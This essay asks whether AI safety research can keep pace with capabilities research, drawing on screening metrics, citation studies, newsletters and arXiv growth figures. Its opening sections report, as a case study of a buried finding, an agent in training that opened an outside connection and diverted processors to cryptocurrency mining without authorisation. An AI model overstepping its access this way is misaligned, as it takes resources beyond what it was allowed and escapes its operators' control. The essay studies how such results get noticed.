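# Whether AI safety research can keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities research

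## What safety researchers need from the AI literature

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm or behaving in unintended ways. Capabilities research tries to make those systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Safety researchers depend on capabilities research for much of their subject matter. For example, anyone who wants to know how a new training method goes wrong will probably start with what its developers wrote about it. But more AI papers now appear each month than anyone can read, so whether safety research can keep pace depends partly on how much of it people produce and partly on how much of the AI literature safety researchers can read.

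### Safety papers and safety-relevant results

Counting safety papers requires a definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a deliberately broad one, though it acknowledges that the field has not agreed on any. This definition covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. Safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in a paper about something else does not qualify the paper, and a paper that relies on benchmark scores to make its case is less likely to qualify.

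That rule works for counting papers but is less useful to a working researcher, because papers on topics other than safety also contain findings that should change what safety researchers believe or do. We call any such finding a safety-relevant result, whatever kind of paper it appears in.

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a capabilities paper by almost any standard. It presents ROME, an agent (a language model that carries out long tasks by running commands and using software tools), and the infrastructure for training it. The abstract describes the infrastructure, a new training algorithm, and ROME's test scores, such as 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The abstract mentions safety only in a phrase about checking the training data.

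On page 15, the team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was prompted or needed for the task. The team then built training data to discourage such behaviour and called for more attention to the problem.

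How much this proves is debatable. The passage is in a section about collecting data and begins with the generation of example runs, but it attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so it is hard to tell which model acted, or at what stage. A follow-up post on X, which some readers took to be Alibaba's, described a less alarming event in which a model told to investigate abnormal processor use had simulated a mining program inside an isolated test environment. Despite this uncertainty, anyone training a similar agent had reason to check their own firewall logs, and safety researchers had reason to ask Alibaba for its records.

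Few seem to have done so at the time. The paper came out in December 2025, and the account had been public and free to read for more than two months when Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covered the finding on 7 March as the work of a "new research paper". A day later, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) traced the burst of interest to a post on X by Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis and had described the passage as "buried in an Alibaba tech report". The account fills about one page of a paper with more than thirty, and a count of safety papers under ETO's rule would very likely, and correctly, leave that paper out.

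### How a result reaches a safety researcher

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free server where researchers post work without waiting for peer review. ETO points out that the leading repositories have no single category for AI safety. A safety researcher who reads the daily listings therefore has to look for relevant papers in more general categories. Years ago, when arXiv was much smaller, a forum user who asked for advice in *What process do you use to stay on top* called it "a morass to navigate".

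Recommenders shorten the list of new papers a researcher has to check. *Scholar Inbox* (Flicke, Angrabeit et al., 2025) describes a free service that ranks each day's new papers for each user, using a model trained on that user's up and down votes. The ranking uses the text of the title and abstract and ignores who wrote the paper, which avoids the bias towards famous authors that comes with finding papers on social media. It would not have helped much with ROME, though, because the title and abstract of *Let It Flow* are about training infrastructure, so the paper would have been unlikely to rank near the top for a researcher whose votes favoured safety papers. In a survey of 1,233 Scholar Inbox users, respondents also relied on search engines, preprint servers and social media, but seldom on another recommender.

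Conferences select papers by peer review and let readers question authors in person, but they have become too large for attendees to see every poster. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of faulty citations, collected 1,898 papers from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 5,287 from the 2025 meeting. Scholar Inbox now includes a planner to help people decide which posters to visit. Companies also publish their own technical reports, some of which are never presented at a conference.

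Much of what safety researchers read has first been selected or summarised by someone else. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* reports that the newsletter, which summarised technical safety work, had 889 subscribers a year after its launch, more than there were researchers in the field. Typically just over half of them opened an issue and 10–15% clicked on a link, so most readers probably read only the summaries. The newsletter's author found material through blogs, Twitter, other newsletters and an early recommender called Arxiv Sanity. Relying on other people's selections is efficient, but these routes are not independent of one another. If the people doing the selecting read only the abstract, those who rely on them will miss any findings that appear only later in the paper.

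There are more such filters now. The reading list *AI Safety Papers* recommends, among others, Jack Clark's Import AI for general AI progress and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for safety papers and policy. Alignment Research Feed collects forum posts, newsletters and podcasts, with a short summary of each. Colleagues also help with filtering. In the forum post *A lot is happening. How do you keep on top of things?*, the writer's regular sources include private Slack and Signal groups, as well as X, newsletters and podcasts. The writer reads about a fifth of the items that reach a "reading inbox" and, by their own guess, misses several things worth knowing each week. The writer also mentions safety professionals, including leaders in the field, who learned of important papers months or years later than they would have wished. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with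 the ROME episode.

AI tools are the newest route to papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, with the referring site recorded for each, to study what changed after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search tool, in February 2023. Relative to readers arriving from Google, those arriving from Bing moved towards less-cited and slightly newer papers, with the median age falling by 0.18 years. This is mildly encouraging for obscure results, but the researchers do not claim that Bing Chat caused the shift, and the tool is now several generations old.

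### Counting papers and reviewing them

Most of the evidence on whether these routes work comes from two fields that have little to do with AI safety. One is scientometrics, the measurement of science through counts of papers, authors and citations. *Scientometrics* (Leydesdorff and Milojević, 2012) traces the field's history from the 1960s, and *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) treats citation analysis as central to it.

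Citation counts are easy to collect and cover millions of papers, so they work well for measuring growth. They are poorly suited to detecting missed findings, meaning published results that were unknown to the people who needed them at the time. A citation database does not distinguish between a citation of *Let It Flow* for its training algorithm and one for the firewall incident. A low count also does not show that nobody read the paper, because many readers never write anything that could cite it.

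The other field is systematic reviewing, which medicine developed furthest. In a systematic review, reviewers try to collect all the evidence on one specific question. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, explain that reviewers set out their methods in a protocol before they start and judge every study against pre-specified criteria. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) divides the work into ten steps. The fourth is searching for studies, which is a case of retrieval, or finding candidate papers in a database or on the web. The fifth is applying the criteria, which is screening. Reviewers check the abstracts, then the full texts of the papers that pass. In its training material, Cochrane (2022) asks that two people do this independently, to reduce error and bias.

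A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, so reviewers have a motive to automate the tedious parts. They also leave behind long lists of papers with human verdicts attached. A researcher can run a language model over the same list and compare its verdicts with the reviewers'. This is called a validation study, and most have used reviews from medicine and software engineering.

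The review method fits AI safety imperfectly because a review team writes down beforehand what it is looking for. Probably no one skimming capabilities papers in January 2026 was looking for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

### How to score a screening tool

Suppose a search turns up 1,000 papers, of which 20 are relevant. A tool selects 30 of the 1,000, and 15 of those 30 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
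|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Discarded | 5 | 965 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the tool finds, 15 out of 20, or 75%; the rest are lost evidence. Precision is the share of the selected papers that are relevant, 15 out of 30, or 50%. Specificity is the share of the irrelevant papers that the tool correctly discards, 965 out of 980, or about 98.5%. Prevalence is the share of all the papers that are relevant, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, and does not depend on the tool.

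Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the measure most people would use first, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee usefulness. The tool made 980 correct decisions (15 selections and 965 discards), so it is 98% accurate. A tool that discarded all 1,000 papers unread would also be 98% accurate, because it would be wrong about only the 20 relevant papers. Its specificity would be 100%, but it would be useless because it would never select a relevant paper.

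Accuracy scores can rank a model that finds no relevant papers above one that finds many. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a 2025 benchmark of 18 language models on three biomedical reviews. On one review, the small model Gemma 7B classified 4,496 papers, found none of the 172 relevant ones, and scored 96.17% for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model, found 82 of the 172 but scored 91.80%, because it also included 281 irrelevant papers. Both models were weak even by the standards of 2025, so their recall is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but accuracy can mislead in this way for any model when few papers are relevant.

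It is worse for the tool to discard a relevant paper, which may never be found, than to let through an irrelevant one, which wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. Madeyski and colleagues suggest counting a missed paper as ten times as bad as a false alarm, although they stress that the right ratio depends on the purpose. At ten to one, the tool in the table scores 65 penalty points (five misses and 15 false alarms) and the tool that discards everything scores 200. Cochrane similarly requires reviewers to maximise sensitivity (another name for recall) when searching, while aiming for reasonable precision. For screening, *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test set built from software engineering reviews, proposes recall of at least 95% with precision around 50%. In the example, that would mean finding 19 of the 20 relevant papers and giving a human 38 to read.

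Such a target is harder to meet when relevant papers are rare. If the same tool, with the same recall and specificity, searched 10,000 papers of which only 20 were relevant, it would still find 15 of them. But it would also select about 153 irrelevant papers, and its precision would drop from 50% to roughly 9%. Safety-relevant results may well be rarer in the capabilities literature than relevant papers are in a typical medical search. If so, a tool that did well in medicine could give a safety researcher far more false alarms than useful papers.

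### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who disagree about whether safety research is keeping pace are sometimes answering different questions. The most literal question is whether the volume of safety work is growing as fast as the volume of capabilities work. That can be measured by counting papers, given a definition of a safety paper. But each new safety paper also adds to what researchers have to read, and a field that doubled its output could still overlook a page like the one in *Let It Flow*.

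Whether researchers notice relevant results, wherever they appear, is a separate question from whether their field keeps up on volume. A small field with good filters might notice them while falling steadily behind on volume, and a large field might miss them if its filters are bad. The evidence comes from citations, records of what people read, and validation studies that report recall and lost evidence.

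Safety researchers also need to notice relevant results in time to act on them, and none of the screening measures accounts for timing. Recall counts a paper found after a year the same as one found the next morning. How soon researchers need a result depends on the decision it would have changed, such as whether to give an agent network access during training. Safety researchers noticed the ROME incident a little over two months late. Whether that was too late depends on who was training similar agents in January and February 2026, and whether they would have acted differently had they known.

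## Three answers: falling behind, keeping up, or catching up with AI help

There are roughly three answers to whether safety researchers can keep up with the AI literature. The pessimistic one is that the number of papers keeps growing but researchers have no more time to read them, so they miss a growing share of what they need. The second is that researchers can keep up because few papers matter and they hear about those quickly. The third is that people cannot read everything, but software can do most of the reading for them. Much of the best evidence for each answer comes from work on science in general, machine learning or robotics, not on AI safety in particular.

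### Falling behind

The pessimistic argument begins with the limit on how much research a person can absorb. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) point out in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* that the size of a literature can change dramatically, but the number of papers a scientist can read and absorb stays about the same.

That number may even be falling in machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, estimate that the field's output doubles every two to three years and find that its abstracts have become harder to read. On the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text, NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Acronyms in titles became ten times as common, and roughly 89% of NeurIPS acronyms appear fewer than ten times, so learning one seldom helps with the next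 paper. However, readability formulas are crude, and six language models rated the same abstracts about as readable in 2022 as in the 1980s, and more readable since.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist who studies faked images, told The Guardian that there is "no chance as an average reader" of following the scientific literature, Futurism reported.

If the number of papers grows faster than the time researchers have to read them, each researcher will read a smaller share. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that crowding also pushes attention towards old work. The smaller share might not matter much if researchers turned to the best new work instead.

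Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, overloaded readers and reviewers stop weighing each new paper on its merits and place it by its relation to papers they already know, so researchers have reason to tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that are hard to place. Second, new ideas interfere with one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, the small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

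Chu and Evans derived six predictions from this and tested them on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, sorted into 241 subjects. All six held. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

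The list of top papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the predicted rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000 (1 would mean the order did not change). New papers in crowded fields were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%. Those that did typically took less than a year, compared with nine years in a small field, which suggests that readers did not find them gradually through other papers' reference lists.

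The last two predictions are about disruption, meaning work that replaces what came before it. Chu and Evans used an index, D, which other researchers had developed. Take all the later papers that cite a given paper, or the works in its reference list, or both. If *a* of them cite only the paper, *b* cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* cite only the references, then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

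A paper's disruption score is close to 1 if it leads people to stop citing its predecessors, and below zero if people usually cite it alongside them. The share of papers scoring above zero fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. The share ranking in the top 5% of all papers for disruption fell from 8.8% to 0.6%.

Although the biggest fields had a smaller share of highly disruptive papers, they still produced more of them each year, since 0.6% of 100,000 papers is 600 and 8.8% of 1,000 is 88. But the pessimistic answer depends on the share, because someone who reads 20 papers a month in a big field is much less likely to come across a highly disruptive one.

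### Objections to Chu and Evans

Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. Fields usually get older as they get bigger, and old fields may settle on a canon whatever their size. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, they compare each subject with itself at different sizes while allowing for the passage of time. In this comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. On that estimate, going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would raise it by 0.18, much less than the 0.49 in the headline comparison.

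The supplement also shows that individual authors changed how they cited as their field grew. When ten times as many papers were appearing, the same engineer's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1%.

The disruption index has drawn the most criticism. If a database records no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and D is 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes much of the apparent long-term decline in disruption to such papers, which became rarer as record-keeping improved. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) attributes the decline to longer reference lists. A paper that cites more works is more likely to cite both an earlier paper and something in that earlier paper's reference list, which lowers the earlier paper's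 D even if research is no less original. The effect could be large in machine learning, where Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the average NeurIPS bibliography grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022.

Researchers who defend the claim that disruptiveness has declined replied to their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reply still found a decline using the critics' own data and regression model. It also lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline, including some that used the text of patents or the turnover of leading firms instead of citations. Three of its five authors wrote the 2023 *Nature* paper that made the decline famous, so their summaries of the critics call for some caution, but bias would be hard-pressed to explain why studies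 using such different methods found a decline.

One exception on their list is AI research. In a study of 646,100 AI papers, average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning took over. AI research was growing quickly after 2014, so Chu and Evans's theory would have predicted a further fall. But the list also includes a study in which AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades, so AI may not be an exception in every respect.

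The other four predictions do not depend on D, but they have a different problem. Many of the most-cited papers describe methods, and citing a method does not mean neglecting newer ideas. Chu and Evans mention that a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and concede that the field has hardly been stagnant. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considered and rejected this explanation for applied physics, where the top papers are not methods papers. AI is probably closer to molecular biology, since so many of its papers cite the same few optimisers and network designs.

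Later work supports parts of the theory. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, used a different database and also found that lists of top papers had become more stable and the papers on them older. In their simulation, growth in the number of papers was enough to produce this pattern. Bao and Teplitskiy's simulation, which gives each scientist a fixed reading budget, only partly agrees. In it, a larger literature made citations more unequal but also increased turnover among the papers cited. According to *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023), how concentration has changed over time is still debated.

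Chu and Evans make a good case that crowding makes it harder for a new paper to become something everyone in its field knows, but a safety-relevant result doesn't need to be that widely known. News of the ROME incident needed to reach the teams training similar agents and the researchers who study them, perhaps a few hundred people. Houssard and colleagues found that the share of papers with no citations after two years has been falling in every discipline they examined, so it may be getting easier for a new paper to reach some readers, even as fewer papers become famous.

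### Keeping up

Fewer people argue in print that they are keeping up, perhaps because those who feel that way have little reason to write about it. Dahlgren comes close in *Consume less AI safety news*, which describes "consuming too much information" as a common failure among people forming views on AI safety. If Dahlgren is right, many researchers would do better to read less and think more.

The strongest support for the claim that most papers add little comes from robotics. *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, by Billard, Detry and colleagues, describes how five senior researchers read more than 300 papers from 2024 on teaching robots by demonstration. They judged only about 20% highly notable. The rest made incremental improvements or applied existing methods in new settings. Someone who somehow read only the notable ones would have had about 60 papers to read that year, which is manageable.

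It is hard to know which fifth to read. The notable papers did not necessarily have more downloads or citations than the others, which weakens the claim that important results spread by themselves. Chu and Evans's finding that successful papers in big fields rise within a year gives that claim some support, but it covers only papers that became famous. The ROME account suggests that word of mouth can take two months to start but can be very fast once it does.

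Defenders of this answer can also point to the growth of safety research, since more safety researchers means more people watching for important results. The *Methodology* page of the *Shallow review*, a yearly survey of the field, estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. A literature that doubles every two to three years grows by 26–41% a year, so on these figures safety's share would be shrinking. However, the two estimates measure different things, and counts of papers are a better guide. Growth in output also wouldn't settle whether safety itself is keeping up. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

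In practice, keeping up means relying on people who survey the research for everyone else. The most ambitious overview is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series by the consultancy Arb Research. It sorts about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, into roughly 70 research agendas. The team attributes the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. If each entry is one agenda, the team spent about 140 hours in total, or roughly ten minutes per link.

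The review acknowledges that it leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of capabilities, uses only public information, and mostly captures work on problems that are already easy to write papers about. The team searched arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added everything by about 120 safety researchers, along with forum posts and other people's reading lists. The search would probably have missed *Let It Flow*. The review is a good guide to safety research, but it was not meant to find safety-relevant results in the capabilities literature.

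The team expects that making such a list by hand will eventually stop being sensible, even with help from language models, and that point may come soon. Language models can also introduce errors. One reader reported that a section listed three works under titles that appeared to be invented, along with a critique that did not seem to exist.

Newsletters come out more often but cover much less. Johannes Gasteiger's monthly *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which carries the description "Obviously, subjective", summarised seven papers in its January 2026 issue. It concentrates on machine learning research and frontier models. According to an earlier issue, it left out posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much safety work appears. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* comes out about every two weeks and had reached issue 86 by 24 November 2026, but it covers general news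 for readers with no technical background.

These services also depend heavily on a few volunteers, so a field that relies on them to keep up can fall behind quickly when one of them gets busy. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, Rohin Shah started that newsletter as a PhD student, still wrote most of it in 2022, and had more than 2,600 subscribers by that May. The latest episode listed for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is from July 2022. A listing from June 2026 showed no issue of Gasteiger's newsletter for four months.

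### Catching up with AI help

The first argument for using software is the number of new papers. The Guardrail (2026), a digest that uses a language model to sort them, reviewed 731 papers in one week of January 2026 and 664 in the next, and picked ten each week. No newsletter writer could read that many, and adding another thousand would require little extra computing.

People can also measure a screening tool's errors with a validation study, which checks its choices against a full list of papers. Nobody has checked a newsletter this way, so nobody knows what share of the important papers it misses. Once users know a tool's errors, they can adjust it or add a second one. When a better model comes out, they can run it over last year's papers and recover some of what the old one missed.

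Some people want to redesign research around the flood of AI-assisted papers. *Let papers flow*, a commentary on an April 2026 paper by He and colleagues, calls the flood "a structural shift to design for" and supports automated review at conferences. The proposal is about peer review, but the same reasoning applies to safety researchers. If AI reduces the work of writing papers, it should also reduce the work of reading them.

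The main objection is that a language model may summarise a paper well without being able to judge it. In Billard and colleagues' study, models wrote good summaries but did not notice when an abstract overstated the results or when a paper revisited a problem that already had solutions. Nadia Figueroa, one of the five senior researchers, told a conference panel that the danger was "fake understanding" rather than fake citations, according to IEEE RAS's *Surviving the Paper Deluge*. The *Shallow review* team had trouble earlier, at the filtering stage. Their language-model filter had "systematic omissions", so they went through a more generously filtered list by hand.

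These experiences are with older models, and AI has improved a great deal since. The objection is also weaker against screening than against automated literature reviews, because a screening tool only has to decide whether a person should look at a paper, not how important the paper is.

### A simple model of reading capacity

Suppose N papers appear each month, and a share p of them contain a safety-relevant result. R researchers each read k papers, which makes Rk readings in total. If a share d of those readings duplicate someone else's, the field gets through Rk(1 − d) different papers, so

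coverage ≤ Rk(1 − d) / N.

Coverage here is the share of the month's papers that at least one researcher reads. If researchers choose papers without regard to relevance, it is also the expected share of safety-relevant papers that they read. Coverage is an upper limit on what the field learns, because a reader may miss a paper's key finding or never tell anyone about it.

If researchers use a filter with recall r and precision q to choose papers, the share of relevant papers that someone reads is at most the smaller of r and qRk(1 − d)/(pN). The first limit applies when researchers have time to read everything the filter selects, and the second when they do not.

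The numbers in the table are invented. We assume that 100 researchers read 20 papers each, that 2% of all papers are relevant, and that, except where stated, half of all readings are duplicates.

| Case | Papers a month | Different papers read | Relevant papers read | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| No filter, no duplication | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 of 200 | 20% |
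| No filter, twice as many papers | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Filter with 75% recall and 50% precision | 10,000 | 300 | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Same filter, twice as many papers | 20,000 | 600 | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| Looser filter with 95% recall and 19% precision | 10,000 | 1,000 | 190 of 200 | 95% |

In this example, perfect coordination doubles coverage but still leaves 80% of the relevant papers unread. It would help more if there were more duplication to remove. If 90% of readings were duplicated, perfect coordination would multiply coverage by ten.

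The filter helps far more, and it keeps helping as the number of papers grows. With 75% recall and 50% precision, the field could read everything selected until about 33,000 papers appeared each month. At 10,000 papers a month, it would have enough spare reading time to use a looser filter that lets through many more false alarms. Low precision when relevant papers are rare is therefore less of a worry, because 100 people could easily divide up 150 false alarms a month that would be tiresome for one person.

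The model overstates the usefulness of filters in one respect. Researchers who share a filter all miss the same papers, whereas those who choose their own miss different ones. The papers a filter misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. One that uses only titles and abstracts would always miss papers like *Let It Flow*.

### Where the answers disagree

Most of the disagreement is about the values of these terms. The pessimistic answer holds only if N grows faster than R and attention is poorly directed. The first condition depends on how quickly the capabilities literature and the safety field are each growing. The relaxed answer can hold even if people read only 10% of all papers, provided that those include nearly all the ones that matter.

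N excludes results that companies never publish and results that appear only in company reports or forum posts. The more of these there are, the less we can rely on any answer based on reading papers.

The case for AI help depends on how many relevant papers AI search misses and how many automated screening then discards. Tools that score well in medicine may not do as well on safety-relevant results.

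Finally, the answers differ on how much harm a missed finding causes. If most missed findings lead to a few weeks of duplicated work, researchers are doing well enough by reading newsletters and talking to colleagues. But if missing one result could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system, even finding 95% of the relevant results may not be enough.

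## How fast the two literatures are growing

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth went from just under 10% a year to about 40%. Journals are seeing something similar. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, gives figures for ScholarOne, the submission platform that Dahl manages. Its journals received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% rise the year before.

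But arXiv covers everything from astrophysics to economics, and safety researchers can ignore most of it. They need to know how much of the growth is in AI, and whether the numbers of safety papers and safety researchers are growing as fast.

### arXiv's submission limit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month across all categories, with no more than three active at once. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers an author with AI tools can reasonably submit. September's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors who submit many low-quality papers, in a statement quoted by the news site 404 Media (Gault, 2026). As a result, other people's papers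 can wait days or weeks.

Rejected papers count towards the limit. However, 闻乐 (2026) explained in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that a paper counts only towards the submitter's limit, not the co-authors'. A team of five could therefore still post ten papers a month.

Submissions have kept rising despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit. Submissions per weekday rose by about 4% from September, which also had 22 weekdays. October's total might have been higher still without the limit.

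The effect is small partly because most authors write far fewer than two papers a month. Contaldi (2026) compared the author lists of mathematics papers from September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out those also listed under computer science. The number of papers more than doubled, from 3,945 to 8,203, while the number of different authors grew by 64%, to 13,536. About two-thirds of the growth in papers came from the larger number of authors, 18% from more papers per author and 15% from smaller teams. The number of people on more than five papers rose from three to 53. But only 23.5% of the September 2026 papers had any author with three or more that month, and the limit could not have affected the rest. Contaldi did not repeat the analysis for AI papers, where the limit might matter more.

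Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to the time its moderators have available. This would also be a problem for anyone who uses arXiv to measure research, because if the limit ever holds numbers down, a flat line on arXiv's chart would reflect the limit rather than how much work researchers are doing.

Late in 2025, arXiv stopped accepting position papers and review articles in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. Safety researchers write a lot of position papers, so an arXiv count that spans the change may understate the growth in safety work.

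### Where the growth comes from

Contaldi used arXiv's monthly totals to work out when growth sped up, and its category counts to see which fields were responsible. The model describes the logarithm of N(t), the number of papers in month t:

ln N(t) = a + bt + Σ cⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ) + month effect + weekday effect + error.

Steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its slope is b, and a slope of 0.086 means 9% growth a year. The terms in the sum let the line bend at each date τⱼ, where its slope changes by cⱼ. The month effect accounts for seasonal patterns such as the summer lull, and the weekday effect corrects for months with more working days.

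Contaldi fitted this to data from January 2010 onwards, with two bends fixed in April 2020 and April 2021 to account for the pandemic. A computer then tried every possible month for further bends. To avoid adding bends that only follow noise, Contaldi compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves but rises with each extra parameter. One more bend lowered the score by 83, and a second by another 41. After those two, adding a third anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 raised the score.

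The first bend falls in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, although Contaldi cannot separate it from the post-pandemic recovery. The second falls between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after several companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision.

The two bends come from different fields. The table gives Contaldi's figures for the main AI categories and some comparisons. The last column shows how far the number of papers from December 2025 to September 2026 was above or below the extrapolated 2022–2025 trend.

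| Category | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | Growth in January–September 2025 | Growth in January–September 2026 | Gap from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% | −4.9% |
| Computation and language (cs.CL) | 44.1% | 21.0% | 19.2% | −21.0% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 17.7% | 20.0% | 25.3% | +5.5% |
| All computer science | 24.2% | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |
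| Everything outside computer science | 8.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% | +17.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 6.1% | 43.6% | +26.5% |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew 8.1% a year, roughly arXiv's historical rate, so the extra growth in those years came from computer science, especially AI. In 2026, growth suddenly sped up in mathematics and other fields, while the trends in cs.AI and cs.CL did not change abruptly. The 2026 surge is therefore mostly in papers that safety researchers have little reason to read.

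AI research is still growing quickly, though. The gap column compares each category with its own past, and cs.AI had been growing by almost half every year. Staying near that trend meant 42.7% more papers in 2026, about as fast as mathematics grew in its record year. At their 2026 rates, cs.AI would double in just under two years, machine learning in about three, and computation and language in about four. Growth in computation and language had already slowed during 2024, which is why the category is now so far below its trend despite growing by 19%.

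Publication in computer science as a whole sped up somewhat. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, count only papers whose main category is computer science and find 36.5% more in January–October 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

The new tools had little visible effect on AI research submissions, although AI researchers presumably adopted them early. Contaldi's comparison of fields suggests one explanation. The increase was largest where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Papers in theoretical particle physics grew by 21.6% in 2026, up from 4.3% the year before, whereas growth in experimental particle physics fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Much AI research depends on experiments that need expensive computing time, which the tools do not provide. Another possibility is that AI researchers took up the tools gradually, so their effect is already part of the field's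 steep growth trend. The submission counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### A disputed figure for AI papers

arXiv gives a much higher growth figure for cs.AI. Its announcement, as both Avasthi and 闻乐 relate, put the growth in that category at more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. Contaldi's rates of 40.5% and 42.7% multiply to a factor of 2.0 over the same two years. (Gault applied the sixfold figure to all of computer science, probably by mistake.)

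The difference may come from what each counted. Contaldi counted papers that ended up in the public listings, including those whose main category isn't cs.AI. If arXiv counted all submissions with cs.AI as the main category, its figure would include papers that moderators later rejected or moved. In that case, the increase has burdened arXiv's moderators much more than its readers. This explanation is a guess, but Contaldi's count is the better measure of what safety researchers have to read, because it leaves out rejected papers.

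Even some of the listed papers contain nothing new. arXiv complains of thin papers on narrow topics and of authors who split one study into several papers. If such papers account for much of the growth, the number of papers is rising faster than the number of findings, and the share worth a safety researcher's time is falling.

Contaldi's own paper shows how little time it now takes to produce a respectable paper. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, with about 60 interactions from Contaldi, who estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Although the paper is useful, it adds to the amount people have to read.

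### Safety's share of all AI research

Safety papers are harder to count because someone has to decide which papers qualify. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose broad definition of safety research appeared at the start. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which a trained classifier picked out of hundreds of millions of articles on all subjects. Annual output more than quadrupled over that period, growing by 312%, or about 33% a year, with an especially large jump in 2023.

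Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was also growing quickly. A fourfold increase in safety research does not raise its share if the total also grows fourfold. On these figures, safety research roughly held its share up to 2023.

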